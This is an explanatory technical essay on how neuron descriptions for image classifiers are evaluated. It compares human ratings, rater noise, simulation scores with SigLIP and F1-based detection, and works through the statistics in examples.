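# Agreement between human judgments and automated scores for vision neuron descriptions

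## What a neuron description claims and how it is scored

An image classifier is a neural network made of layers of simple computing elements, called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the layer before and passes on a new number. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections without assigning a role to any single neuron, but some neurons come to respond to recognisable things. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) identify one that detects table lamps in a network for classifying places, and another that detects bicycle wheels in a network for classifying objects. A neuron description is a short text, such as "table lamps", that states what one neuron responds to. Work on these descriptions belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how networks arrive at their outputs.

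A single layer can hold thousands of elements, so researchers have built programs to describe them and must then check whether the descriptions are right. Some researchers show people the images that an element responds to most and ask whether the description fits. Others have a model predict the element's responses from the description alone, or they collect or synthesise images that fit the description and measure the element's response to them. The same description can do well on one of these checks and badly on another, and which result deserves more trust depends on what each check measures.

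### Units, activations and probe images

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word "unit" for any part of a network that yields one number per input. Units include single neurons, weighted sums of neurons, and features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. A channel of a convolutional network produces a grid of numbers, one for each location in the image, so the grid must first be reduced to a single number. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) does this by taking the mean. It also follows the common practice of calling a channel a neuron, so a "neuron description" may describe a whole channel.

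A unit's activation is the number it outputs for an image. To study a unit, a researcher runs a collection of images, called the probe dataset, through the network and records the unit's activation for each one. The probe dataset may consist of validation images of the kind the network was built to classify or of images assembled for the purpose, and the choice matters. Oikarinen and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who found that neurons in the language model BERT that looked interpretable on one dataset seemed to do something completely different on another. Oikarinen and colleagues also want the images used for scoring to be different from those used for writing the description, since otherwise a description can get credit for fitting peculiarities of one collection.

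On their account, a description approximates the function that leads from an image to the unit's activation. It should tell a reader which images activate the unit strongly and which do not, and both halves count. Whoever labels a unit "dog" claims that the images which activate it show dogs, and also that images of dogs activate it. A unit that responds only to dogs in snow bears out the first claim and refutes the second. A unit that responds to dogs and fire engines refutes the first. (Some recent descriptions concern something else, namely how a change in the unit's activation alters the network's output. Testing those takes different experiments.)

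### How the methods arrive at a text

One family of methods picks descriptions from a list of concepts. Network Dissection, the earliest, uses Broden, a dataset of images labelled, mostly at the pixel level, with more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit, the method keeps the image locations with the top 0.5% of activations, compares them with the labelled regions for every concept, and assigns the concept with the greatest overlap, provided the overlap exceeds 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. This threshold is stricter than it seems, because if a concept covers 5% of the pixels and the unit's regions cover 0.5%, the overlap cannot exceed 0.1. The fixed list of concepts is a more serious limitation. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching a concept absent from Broden will score poorly, however clear its meaning.

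CLIP-Dissect does not need the labels. It uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. The method scores every probe image against every concept, records the unit's activation on each image, and picks the concept whose scores best match the activations. The concepts can be any set of words; Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English ones. INVERT, by Bykov and colleagues (2023), searches a dataset's class labels, and logical combinations of them such as "dog or cat", for the one whose images most reliably activate the unit more than other images do. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a unit by a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. The concept labels come either from the dataset or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. A weighted sum suits units that respond to more than one kind of image. One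 of the paper's examples, neuron 136, responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals.

The other family writes free text. Hernandez and colleagues introduced MILAN in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). Annotators wrote captions for the image regions that units respond to most, and a small model learned from those captions to write new ones. Kopf and colleagues, in *CoSy* (2024), set out how MILAN chooses among candidate texts: it maximises weighted pointwise mutual information, which in its usual form is

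log p(text | regions) − λ log p(text).

The first term is higher when the description fits the regions. The second lowers the score of stock phrases that would be likely for almost any unit, and λ sets the size of this penalty. For one unit, MILAN generated "Dog noses" where a person had written "noses"; for another, it generated "Grass" where a person had written "green animals and plants". The descriptions in each pair differ in how much they cover but do not contradict each other.

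Describe-and-Dissect, by Bai and colleagues, replaces MILAN's purpose-built captioner with ready-made language models and also uses the images that most activate the neuron. MAIA, by Shaham and colleagues, is an agent built on a language model that can inspect activating images, generate new ones and edit existing ones before it describes the neuron.

### One form for nearly every check

Oikarinen and colleagues show that evaluation by a panel of raters and evaluation by a correlation computed by a program both reduce to the same three parts, and they fit the evaluations of 19 studies into this scheme. The first part is an activation vector, which lists the unit's activation on each probe image. The second is a concept vector of the same length, which records whether the description applies to each image, or the probability that it does. The third is a measure that compares the two vectors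 and returns a score.

The activation vector is easy to get by running the network, but the concept vector is harder. People can judge the images one by one, so that each entry is the fraction of raters who think the description applies. A labelled dataset such as Broden already contains the entries, but only for the concepts in its vocabulary. A model such as SigLIP can quickly estimate how well any text fits each image, but it makes mistakes. Researchers can also create images to fit the description by giving it to an image generator as a prompt. They then enter 1 for each generated image and 0 for ordinary images from a dataset, as *CoSy* does.

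A few checks fall outside the scheme. Hernandez and colleagues, for example, scored MILAN's descriptions by their similarity to captions that people had written for the same units. This score doesn't directly use the unit's activations, and it depends on the assumption that each unit has one correct description. Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that assumption for units that respond to several unrelated things or to a graphical pattern with no name.

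### Recall, precision, IoU and correlation

Three of the common measures need yes-or-no lists. The researcher makes these by counting the unit as active on an image if its activation is in some top fraction, say the top 5%, and the concept as present if its entry is at least 0.5. Let A be the number of images that activate the unit, C the number that show the concept, and B the number that do both.

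- Recall is B / A, the share of activating images that show the concept.
- Precision is B / C, the share of images showing the concept that activate the unit.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is B / (A + C − B), the images that do both as a share of those that do either.

Pearson correlation needs no cut-off and uses the activations as they stand. With aᵢ for the activation on image i, cᵢ for the concept entry, and n for the number of images, it is

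$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

where μ is the mean of each list and σ its standard deviation. The result is 1 if the two lists rise and fall in exact proportion, near 0 if they have no linear relation, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

The definitions above treat the description as a prediction of the unit's activity. One can equally treat the unit as a detector for the concept, which swaps precision and recall. Zhou and colleagues (2015) did this, so what they call precision is recall as defined here. The F1-score, another common choice, equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU.

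Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the measures with six probe images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A hypothetical unit activates only on the first three, so its activation vector is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The correct description, "pet", has an identical concept vector. "Dog" gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, "cat" gives 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and "animal" gives six ones. The recall, precision and IoU values below are theirs; the correlations follow from the formula.

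| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.45 |
| pet | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 1 |
| animal | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 | undefined |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet". Precision gives perfect scores to both "dog" and "cat", although "cat" misses two of the three activating images. Only "pet" gets a perfect IoU. Correlation is also highest for "pet", and it is undefined for "animal" because a list of six ones does not vary. A description that applies to every image doesn't help predict which of them activate the unit.

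The same thing happens with real raters. Someone who sees only the most activating images, such as a dog, a cat and a dog, can reasonably accept "animal" because none of the images show that a bear fails to activate the unit. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) make this objection to earlier crowd studies, which they say measured only recall. Generated images have the opposite weakness. Images made from the prompt "dog" would all activate the unit, but they would not show that cats activate it too.

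The example is unrealistically easy in one respect, because half of its images activate the unit. A real unit may respond to only a tiny fraction of the probe dataset, as sparse autoencoder features usually do. Several measures that work on balanced examples fail to distinguish right from wrong descriptions when the concept is rare, though IoU and correlation still distinguished them in tests by Oikarinen and colleagues.

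### Plausibility and faithfulness

A description is plausible if it convinces a person who has seen some of the unit's images. It is faithful if it predicts which images activate the unit and which do not. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) draw the same distinction in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of the parallel work on language models. They write that free-text explanations written by a language model are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to be faithful.

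Neuron 136 shows how human judgments and automated scores can disagree. "Snow and skiing" will seem right to anyone who looks at its most activating images, because the neuron does respond most strongly to snow and skiing. But the description omits the dog-like animals, which activate the neuron less. In their paper on linear explanations, Oikarinen and Weng argue against dismissing lower activations as noise. They report that the highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different from the top ones and hard to predict from them. A description can also predict activations well without helping a reader understand the neuron, as may happen with a weighted sum of five concepts.

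Whether a check measures plausibility or faithfulness doesn't depend on whether a person or a program performs it. People provide evidence of faithfulness when they label images from the whole range of activations without knowing which ones activated the unit. A program that compares a description with only the top images ignores how the unit responds to other images, as does a person who makes the same comparison.

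### Agreement about a description and agreement about a method

Human raters and a simulation can agree or disagree about a single description. They would agree about the label "snow and skiing" for neuron 136, for example, if both scored it highly. To test for this agreement in general, researchers score many descriptions with both checks and see whether the same ones do well. Anyone relying on the label of a particular unit needs this kind of agreement.

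Two checks can also agree about which methods write the best descriptions. To measure this agreement, one averages each method's scores over many units under each check and compares the resulting rankings, usually by Spearman correlation. This is the Pearson correlation between ranks, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones. In *Beyond Top Activations*, the later version of the crowd study, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues examine which methods are most accurate. The correlation needs careful interpretation when few methods are compared. With five methods, swapping two neighbours in one ranking lowers it only from 1 to 0.9, and the probability of identical rankings by chance is 1 in 120. With three methods, that probability is 1 in 6.

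Agreement on single descriptions and agreement on the ranking of methods don't imply each other. Two noisy checks can differ on many single descriptions and still rank the methods alike, because averaging cancels errors that favour no method. Two checks may also agree fairly well from unit to unit within each method and yet rank the methods differently, if one check scores broad descriptions too highly and one method tends to write them. Neither kind of agreement makes a description correct. For a neuron that responds only to pets, two checks that both measure recall will agree perfectly that "animal" is as good a label as "pet".

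## What human raters measure

Researchers have used five tasks to evaluate neuron descriptions with human raters. Raters judge a text in some tasks, while others involve no text. Only one task tests whether a text fits images other than those at the extremes of the unit's activation range.

| Task | What the rater sees | Question | What the answers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | The most activating images and a description | How well does the description fit these images? | Fit to the top images |
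| Choosing | The most activating images and several descriptions | Which description fits best? | Fit compared with the other texts on offer |
| Writing | The most activating images | What do these images have in common? | What a person would call the top images |
| Marking | A description and a batch of images, without their activations | Which of these images show the concept? | Entries of the concept vector |
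| Predicting | The most and least activating images | Which new image activates the unit strongly? | Whether people can recognise the unit's pattern |

Human studies usually ask people to rate descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the crowd studies of Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect all showed people a neuron's most activating images with one or more descriptions and asked how well the text matched the images.

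MILAN learned from descriptions written by crowd workers. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) reports that these descriptions cover 20,000 neurons. MILAN describes a neuron from the 15 images that activate it most. Annotators who write unaided have no suggested description to agree with. A person shown ten buses and the word "vehicles" may well agree, but the same person, asked to write something, would probably write "buses". It is harder to compare the person's text with the method's afterwards. If both texts come from the same top images, they can match perfectly and share the same omissions. In MILAN's case, the comparison also rewards the model for writing like its annotators, since it learned from them.

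In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people understand units without text descriptions. Raters looked at the images that activate a unit most and least, then predicted which new image would activate it strongly. This scores the unit rather than a label, but it can help explain why a label is bad. If people can predict a unit easily and a method labels it badly, the method is probably at fault. If people can't predict it, there may be no short description to find. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel later introduced an automated measure of single-unit interpretability in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, and its results correlate well with human ones.

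### The ratings of CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect

In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng first judged descriptions themselves, comparing each with the neuron's five most activating images. They coloured a description green if it matched, yellow if it matched but was too generic, and red if it did not match. They also checked 500 randomly chosen neurons and found CLIP-Dissect's description a good match for 65.5% of them on average. These judgments could be biased because they were rating their own method, a concern the paper's crowd study partly addresses. It covered 200 neurons per layer, and three raters per neuron used a five-point scale to score how well the description fitted the top images. Oikarinen and Weng present the results as further support for their method.

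The crowd study's ratings were more independent, but it had no yellow category. Raters had to give a 3 or a 4 both to labels that were too generic and to specific labels that fit only some of the images, so the average score does not distinguish between these two problems.

Bai and colleagues also had crowd workers rate descriptions and pick the best one for each neuron. Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions got the highest average ratings, and raters picked them more than twice as often as those of the best competing method. Picking the best description has an advantage over rating each one on a scale, since raters will usually prefer "buses" to "vehicles" when they see both. But the winning description may still be poor, because raters only compare it with the others shown.

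A smaller comparison in the same paper raises the question of how small a difference people can record on a five-point scale. Describe-and-Dissect captions a neuron's top images, has a language model summarise the captions into five candidate descriptions, and generates ten images from each candidate. It then selects a description with a scoring function that depends mainly on how strongly the neuron responds to the generated images. Bai and colleagues tried several scoring functions and had people rate the descriptions that each one selected. For three of the functions, the descriptions averaged between 3.91 and 3.95 over 276 ratings, after neurons that looked uninterpretable were excluded.

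The method may be robust to the choice of function, as Bai and colleagues conclude from results like these, but the rating scale could hardly have detected a difference this small. If each variant had 276 ratings of its own, with a standard deviation of about one point, the standard error of each average would be 0.06, which is larger than the 0.04 gap between the variants. Each variant would need roughly 5,000 ratings for that gap to reach two standard errors of the difference, or somewhat fewer if the same people rated the same neurons under every variant.

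A second problem, which more ratings would not fix, is that all the candidates summarize captions of the same top images, so nearly all of them should fit those images reasonably well. The scoring functions are meant to detect a difference in how the neuron responds to new images, but the raters never saw those responses. Dropping the uninterpretable neurons narrows the range of ratings further, because it removes the cases most likely to get a 1 or a 2. The remaining average therefore measures the method only on the neurons that are easiest to describe.

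### Why a top-image rating amounts to recall

The argument that such ratings measure only recall comes from Oikarinen and colleagues, in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, and it takes only a few steps. Let T be the k images that activate the unit most, and let cᵢ be 1 if the rater thinks the description fits image i and 0 if not. A rater who is asked how well the text fits the images shown, and who answers literally, reports the share of them that it fits:

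$$\text{rating} \propto \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in T} c_i$$

If the unit counts as active only on the images in T, then the number of activating images, A, is k, and the number of those that show the concept, B, is the sum in the formula. The rating is therefore proportional to B / A, which is recall. Precision and IoU also require C, the number of images in the whole dataset that show the concept, which raters cannot determine from T. Because the rating depends only on recall, replacing a description with a broader one can never lower a literal rater's score.

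CLIP-Dissect's figures include a neuron that responds to buses, from a network trained on the Places365 scene dataset. A version of MILAN labelled it "vehicles". In a hypothetical version of this case, 1,000 of 10,000 probe images show vehicles, 50 of those show buses, and 15 of the bus images show school buses. The neuron activates on all 50 bus images and nothing else, but most strongly on school buses, so the ten images the rater sees are all school buses. For the correlations below, the neuron is counted as either on or off.

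| Label | Share of the ten top images it fits | Recall over all 50 activating images | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bus | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| vehicle | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| school bus | 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.55 |

A literal rater gives all three labels full marks. "Vehicle" gets full marks even though 950 of the 1,000 vehicle images don't activate the unit. "School bus" does too, even though it misses 35 of the 50 images that activate the unit, so the rating isn't even a good estimate of recall if more than the very top images count as activating. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA do produce overly specific descriptions like this, which Oikarinen and colleagues attribute to the focus on highly activating images.

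Real raters are not this literal. Most people would mark "vehicle" down when every picture shows a bus, just as Oikarinen and Weng coloured such labels yellow, so actual ratings mix recall with a preference for informative words. However, that preference is not evidence about the unit. Another unit might activate on all 1,000 vehicles but, like the first, most strongly on school buses. The rater would see the same ten pictures and, if consistent, would have to give each label the same score as before. A rater who prefers "bus" would therefore be right about the first unit but wrong about this one, for which "vehicle" is correct and "bus" is too narrow.

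Raters need to see images from outside the top ten to tell the two units apart. Oikarinen and Weng discuss part of this problem in an appendix to *CLIP-Dissect*, which covers the limits of displaying only five top images and shows a wider range for some neurons. A wider range of activating images would show that "school bus" is too narrow a description. Showing that "vehicle" is too broad requires images of vehicles that don't activate the unit, which the marking task can include.

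### What top-image ratings are good for

The best argument for top-image ratings is their price. Marking every image in a 50,000-image dataset for a single description costs about $600, by the estimate of Oikarinen and colleagues in *Beyond Top Activations*. That figure assumes three raters per image and $0.06 for a task of 15 images. If a top-image rating cost as much as one such task, three people could give their opinion of a description for under 20 cents. (Choosing the images cleverly and combining the ratings statistically brings the cost of the marking task down to $2.16 per description, but that still requires a second model to guide the choice of images.)

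An important advantage of human ratings is that they also test whether a person can understand the description, which most automated scores do not. MAIA sometimes returns the description "Undetermined Selectivity". SigLIP will still compute a score for each image, and those scores will correlate to some degree with the unit's activations. A person asked whether ten photographs show undetermined selectivity will notice that the question makes no sense.

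A low rating is also more informative than a high one. If a clear description fits none of the images that activate a unit most, it fails to explain the unit's strongest responses, and raters have little need to check the other 49,990 images. Top-image ratings are therefore a reasonable way to filter out bad descriptions with little effort. The studies above used them for the more ambitious task of comparing methods whose descriptions mostly fit the top images already.

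How much top-image ratings miss may also depend on the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoder features are easier than neurons to describe from highly activating images alone, because each feature tends to respond to one kind of thing. If that is right, a top-image rating misses less about a feature's weaker activations, though it still would not show that a label is too broad. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) and others have begun to compare these features with neurons in human studies.

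### How often raters are wrong

One weakness of the marking task is that raters make mistakes. In the first version of their crowd study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues chose five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard". For each neuron, they had nine workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk mark each of 300 images, then compared the answers with the ImageNet labels. The workers were wrong 13% of the time. For the final version, the researchers repeated the test with ten neurons and 600 images per neuron, again with nine raters per image, and the estimated error rate rose to about 23%.

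Either rate would be tolerable if half the images showed the concept. Most concepts are rare, though, and then the mistakes swamp the correct answers. Take a concept present in 50 of 50,000 images, and a unit that activates on exactly those 50, so that the description is perfect. One rater with an error rate of 13% marks about 44 of the 50 correctly. The same rater also marks 13% of the other 49,950 images, which is about 6,500 false positives. In general, if a share p of the images shows the concept and raters err at rate η, the measured correlation equals the true one multiplied by

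$$(1-2\eta)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = p(1-\eta)+(1-p)\eta$$

where q is the share of images that the rater marks. With p = 0.001 and η = 0.13 the factor is 0.07. The perfect description, whose correlation ought to be 1, scores 0.07.

The final error rate makes matters worse, and majority voting helps less than one might hope. The voting figures assume that raters err independently.

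| Who labels each image | Error after voting | True positives | False positives | Correlation of a perfect description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, 13% error | 13% | 44 | 6,500 | 0.07 |
| One rater, 23% error | 23% | 39 | 11,500 | 0.04 |
| Majority of three, 23% error each | 13% | 43 | 6,700 | 0.07 |
| Majority of nine, 23% error each | 3.5% | 48 | 1,700 | 0.16 |

Noise affects comparisons between descriptions because the factor by which it lowers a score depends on p, and scores for rare concepts fall by a larger proportion. In the bus example, "vehicle" applies to 10% of the images and "school bus" to 0.15%, and their true correlations were 0.21 and 0.55. With a single rater who errs on 23% of images, the correlations fall to 0.08 and 0.03, so "vehicle" scores higher even though it is the worse label. "Bus" drops from 1 to 0.09, barely above "vehicle". Uncorrected rater error therefore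 favours broad descriptions, as top-image ratings also tend to, though for a different reason.

These figures are probably too pessimistic, because they assume that a rater is as likely to mistake a bus for a lizard as to mistake a salamander for one. If raters make mistakes mainly on lookalikes, a whole dataset will contain far fewer than 11,500 mistakes. The final study tested a statistical model that gives each image its own error rate, but this model recovered the true correlations slightly less well than one with a single rate for all images. The researchers are not certain why, but suggest that even nine ratings may be too few to estimate a separate rate for each image.

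Not all of the 23% is the raters' fault, because the ImageNet labels used as the right answers contain some errors and ambiguities. Working conditions also matter. The main study paid workers five cents for a 15-image task that takes around 15 seconds.

### How far raters agree with one another

Agreement between raters gives another view of the same noise, and it does not depend on the ImageNet labels. The final study reports Fleiss's kappa, which is

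$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ the rate expected by chance. Identical answers give a kappa of 1, and random ones about 0.

| Raters and material | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|
| Three of the study's authors, ten test neurons | 0.774 |
| Crowd workers, ten test neurons | 0.395 |
| Crowd workers, main study, ResNet-50 | 0.274 |
| Crowd workers, main study, vision transformer | 0.191 |

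The lowest kappa, 0.191, indicates little agreement beyond chance. If chance agreement were 60%, two raters with this kappa would give the same answer for only about 68% of images.

The authors and the crowd workers judged the same concepts on the ten test neurons, so the gap between the two groups suggests that much of the noise comes from haste or inattention. However, the authors rated only 150 samples each, and they knew what the task was for. Better raters would improve such a study but would cost more.

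The crowd workers' error rate was 23%. If they erred independently and equally often on every image, their kappa on the test neurons could not exceed (1 − 2 × 0.23)², or 0.29, but it was 0.395. Mistakes must therefore be more common on some images or concepts than on others, which fits the salamander objection above. Adding raters may also help less than the voting table suggests, because a picture that misleads most people will mislead most of nine raters as well.

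Agreement fell further in the main study, where the texts came from description methods. The test neurons' descriptions named ImageNet classes or groups of classes and were chosen to be unambiguous, while the main study included texts as vague as "Undetermined Selectivity". Low agreement is therefore partly due to the descriptions themselves. If competent readers can't agree on which images a text applies to, the text makes no definite prediction about the unit, so it would be wrong to treat their disagreement purely as noise to average away.

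Human ratings can also reflect what the raters know. The researchers warn that because crowd workers are not experts, the evaluation may favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge. For example, one neuron in the vision transformer seems to respond only to Alpine ibex and mountain goats. A rater who cannot tell an ibex from other horned animals will mark too many images for the label "Alpine ibex" but few wrong ones for "animal with horns". Adding raters with the same gap in their knowledge would repeat the mistake, so the researchers suggest recruiting experts for specialised domains.

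## Predicting activations from a description (simulation scores)

A simulation score measures how well a description predicts a unit's activations. A model called the simulator receives the description and an image that was not used to write it, and predicts how strongly the unit will activate. It repeats this over a dataset, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the unit's real activations. The simulator in effect does the crowd workers' marking task, because it fills in the concept vector. It can easily handle 10,000 images per description, while the final crowd study used 180.

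### From language models to vision

The procedure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which applied it to GPT-2 XL, an older and fairly small language model. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the set-up. Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) through GPT-2 XL and found the five that activated a given neuron most. GPT-4 read those five, with the activation on each token, and wrote a short description. To simulate the neuron, GPT-4 then received the description and some new excerpts, and predicted an activation for every token.

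Most descriptions scored poorly. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8.

Bills and colleagues also had a stricter test, ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the network's output changes. It takes a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on correlation. In their lecture notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report that Bills and colleagues found correlation a reasonable proxy for ablation scoring. They also mention a worry about steganography, where a description might help the simulator predict activations in a way that people can't follow. As a check, Bills and colleagues confirmed that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores.

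Oikarinen and Weng brought simulation to vision in their 2024 paper on linear explanations. They wanted a simulator that could handle any textual concept and any image, that would judge images much as a person does, and that was not the model that wrote the descriptions. The last requirement rules out using GPT-4 for both jobs, since a model that gets a concept wrong when writing a description will probably get it wrong again when simulating. They chose a SigLIP model, which estimates the probability that an image shows the concept. This is closer to a question a person could answer than GPT-4's task, which was to predict activation values directly.

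### How SigLIP supplies the prediction

SigLIP consists of two networks, one for texts and one for images, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training makes the dot product of the two embeddings large when the text fits the image. If T is the embedding of the concept's name and I that of the image, Oikarinen and Weng convert the dot product into a probability by

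$$P(\text{concept}\mid\text{image})=\sigma\big(a\,(T\cdot I+b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability is one half when the similarity T·I equals −b, and a sets how sharply the probability changes around that point. The values of a and b are the same for every concept and are chosen so that the probabilities best fit the labels of ImageNet validation images. These labels are extended with broader categories, such as "dog" for each breed.

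This step can't change the order in which SigLIP ranks images for a single concept, but it does change the spacing between their scores, which affects the correlation. It matters even more when concepts are summed, because the probabilities for "snow" and "dog" have to be on the same scale.

SigLIP also suits the task better than the original CLIP because it was trained to score each text separately. For a photograph of a husky in snow, it can score both "husky" and "snow" near 1, whereas CLIP's training divides the probability between them.

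For a description made of concepts c₁, c₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the predicted activation for image x is

$$s(x)=\sum_j w_j\,P(c_j\mid x)$$

A description from MILAN or CLIP-Dissect counts as a single concept with a weight of 1. The image embeddings don't depend on the description, so the researcher can compute them once and reuse them for every unit. This makes it practical to score each description on 10,000 ImageNet images. By comparison, Bills and colleagues used five to ten text excerpts, according to Oikarinen and Weng.

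### A worked example

A hypothetical neuron, like neuron 136, responds strongly to snow and more weakly to dogs. With a = 100 and b = −0.10, a similarity of 0.10 gives a probability of one half. A picture of a ski slope with a similarity of 0.14 to "snow" gets σ(4) = 0.98, and a picture of a husky on grass, with a similarity of 0.08 to the same word, gets σ(−2) = 0.12. The table gives the probabilities for six images and the prediction from "3 × snow + 2 × dog".

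| Image | P(snow) | P(dog) | Predicted activation | Real activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ski slope | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2.96 | 3.0 |
| Snowy street | 0.88 | 0.02 | 2.68 | 2.4 |
| Husky on grass | 0.12 | 0.98 | 2.32 | 2.0 |
| Terrier | 0.01 | 0.95 | 1.93 | 1.6 |
| Bus | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0 |
| Teapot | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

The weighted sum correlates with the real activations at 0.99. The correlation is 0.79 for "snow" alone and only 0.20 for "dog" alone, because the two snow scenes activate the neuron more than the dogs do.

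Multiplying every predicted value by ten would not change the correlation score, because correlation does not depend on the scale of the predictions. Ablation scoring needs the right scale, so for that test Oikarinen and Weng fit two further numbers that stretch and shift the predictions before putting them into the network.

Scores on real neurons are much lower than in this example. Oikarinen and Weng's own best method averaged a correlation of 0.38 across the neurons in the last block of layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier. At that correlation, a rescaled prediction can account for about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variance in a neuron's activations. The same method averaged 0.07 on ablation scoring, where 1 is perfect and a constant prediction gets 0.

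### Why scoring needs separate images

A method that searches a long list of concepts will find some that fit by accident. Oikarinen and Weng's main list has 8,438 concepts. If each were present or absent at random in the six images above, it would have a 1 in 64 chance of matching any given on-off pattern, so about 130 concepts would match perfectly. With thousands of images, a perfect accidental match is practically impossible, but the concept the search selects will still tend to score slightly higher on the images used in the search than on others.

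Oikarinen and Weng therefore split the probe dataset into three parts. They fit the weights on 70% of the images and use another 10% to choose the number of concepts, adding a concept only if it raises the correlation on that 10% by more than 0.02. They compute the score on the remaining 20%, which is where the 10,000 ImageNet images come from.

Using separate images does not correct for errors that the explainer and simulator share. If both models mistake wolves for huskies, the label "husky" will also score well on new pictures of wolves. Oikarinen and Weng use two different SigLIP models for the two roles, but models from one family probably share some mistakes.

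### Top-and-random sampling

Bills and colleagues could not run GPT-4 over a whole dataset for every neuron, and small random samples work badly for units that rarely activate. A unit that responds to one input in a thousand has a 1% chance of responding to any of ten random inputs. If it responds to none, the correlation is undefined.

Their remedy was top-and-random sampling, which scores a description on a mix of random inputs and inputs that activate the unit strongly. Atkinson and Feucht give a second reason to include the top inputs: many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short description can cover everything they do, and the top inputs show how well the method might work if that problem were solved.

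Scores from such samples are higher, and whether they are too high depends on what one wants to measure. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, compared the two kinds of sample and got significantly lower scores from random text alone. They argue that this partly reflects the small samples. Much of the correlation comes from a few very large activations, which a small random sample will usually miss, so its score underestimates how well the description predicts activations across the full data. Their sparse autoencoder features still beat the baselines on random samples.

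Oikarinen and Weng simulate activations for every image in the test set, so they don't have to choose a subset. An average of 0.38 on their test is therefore not comparable with a score of 0.38 on a mixture of top-activating and random images. Oikarinen and colleagues later found that scoring on such a mixture often fails to penalise labels that are too broad.

### Yes-or-no scoring

In a simpler version of simulation, which the non-profit research group EleutherAI calls detection, the judge predicts only whether the unit activates. In EleutherAI's tests on language models, the judge read whole passages and picked out those that contained the feature, instead of predicting a number for every token. The activating passages came from across the range of activations, and twenty random passages that did not activate the feature served as controls. Detection is easier than full simulation, so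 smaller and cheaper models can do it.

A vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, can do the same for images. The researcher sets aside some images that activate the unit and some that don't, uses the model to classify each one by whether the description applies, and summarises the results as an F1-score. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label sparse autoencoder features from their top-activating samples, and gave each label an F1-score from a held-out classification task. One label, about the direction that objects face, scored 0.8.

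How good an F1 score of 0.8 is depends on what share of the held-out images activate the unit. F1 is 2B / (A + C), where A is the number of activating images, C is the number of images for which the model outputs yes, and B is the number that are both. If the model outputs yes for 80% of the activating images and 20% of the rest, F1 is 0.8 when half of the images activate the unit, but about 0.44 when a tenth do.

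| Held-out images | F1 of this model | F1 if the answer is always yes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 activating, 10 not | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 100 activating, 9,900 not | 0.07 | 0.02 |

On the balanced set, even an uninformative label like "an image" gets an F1-score of 0.67, so 0.8 is a modest improvement. On the realistic set, false positives far outnumber true positives, as they did with the crowd workers. An F1-score is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report the proportion of activating images in the test set. Batra and colleagues use their labels only as a qualitative check and review them lightly by hand, which seems about right for that purpose.

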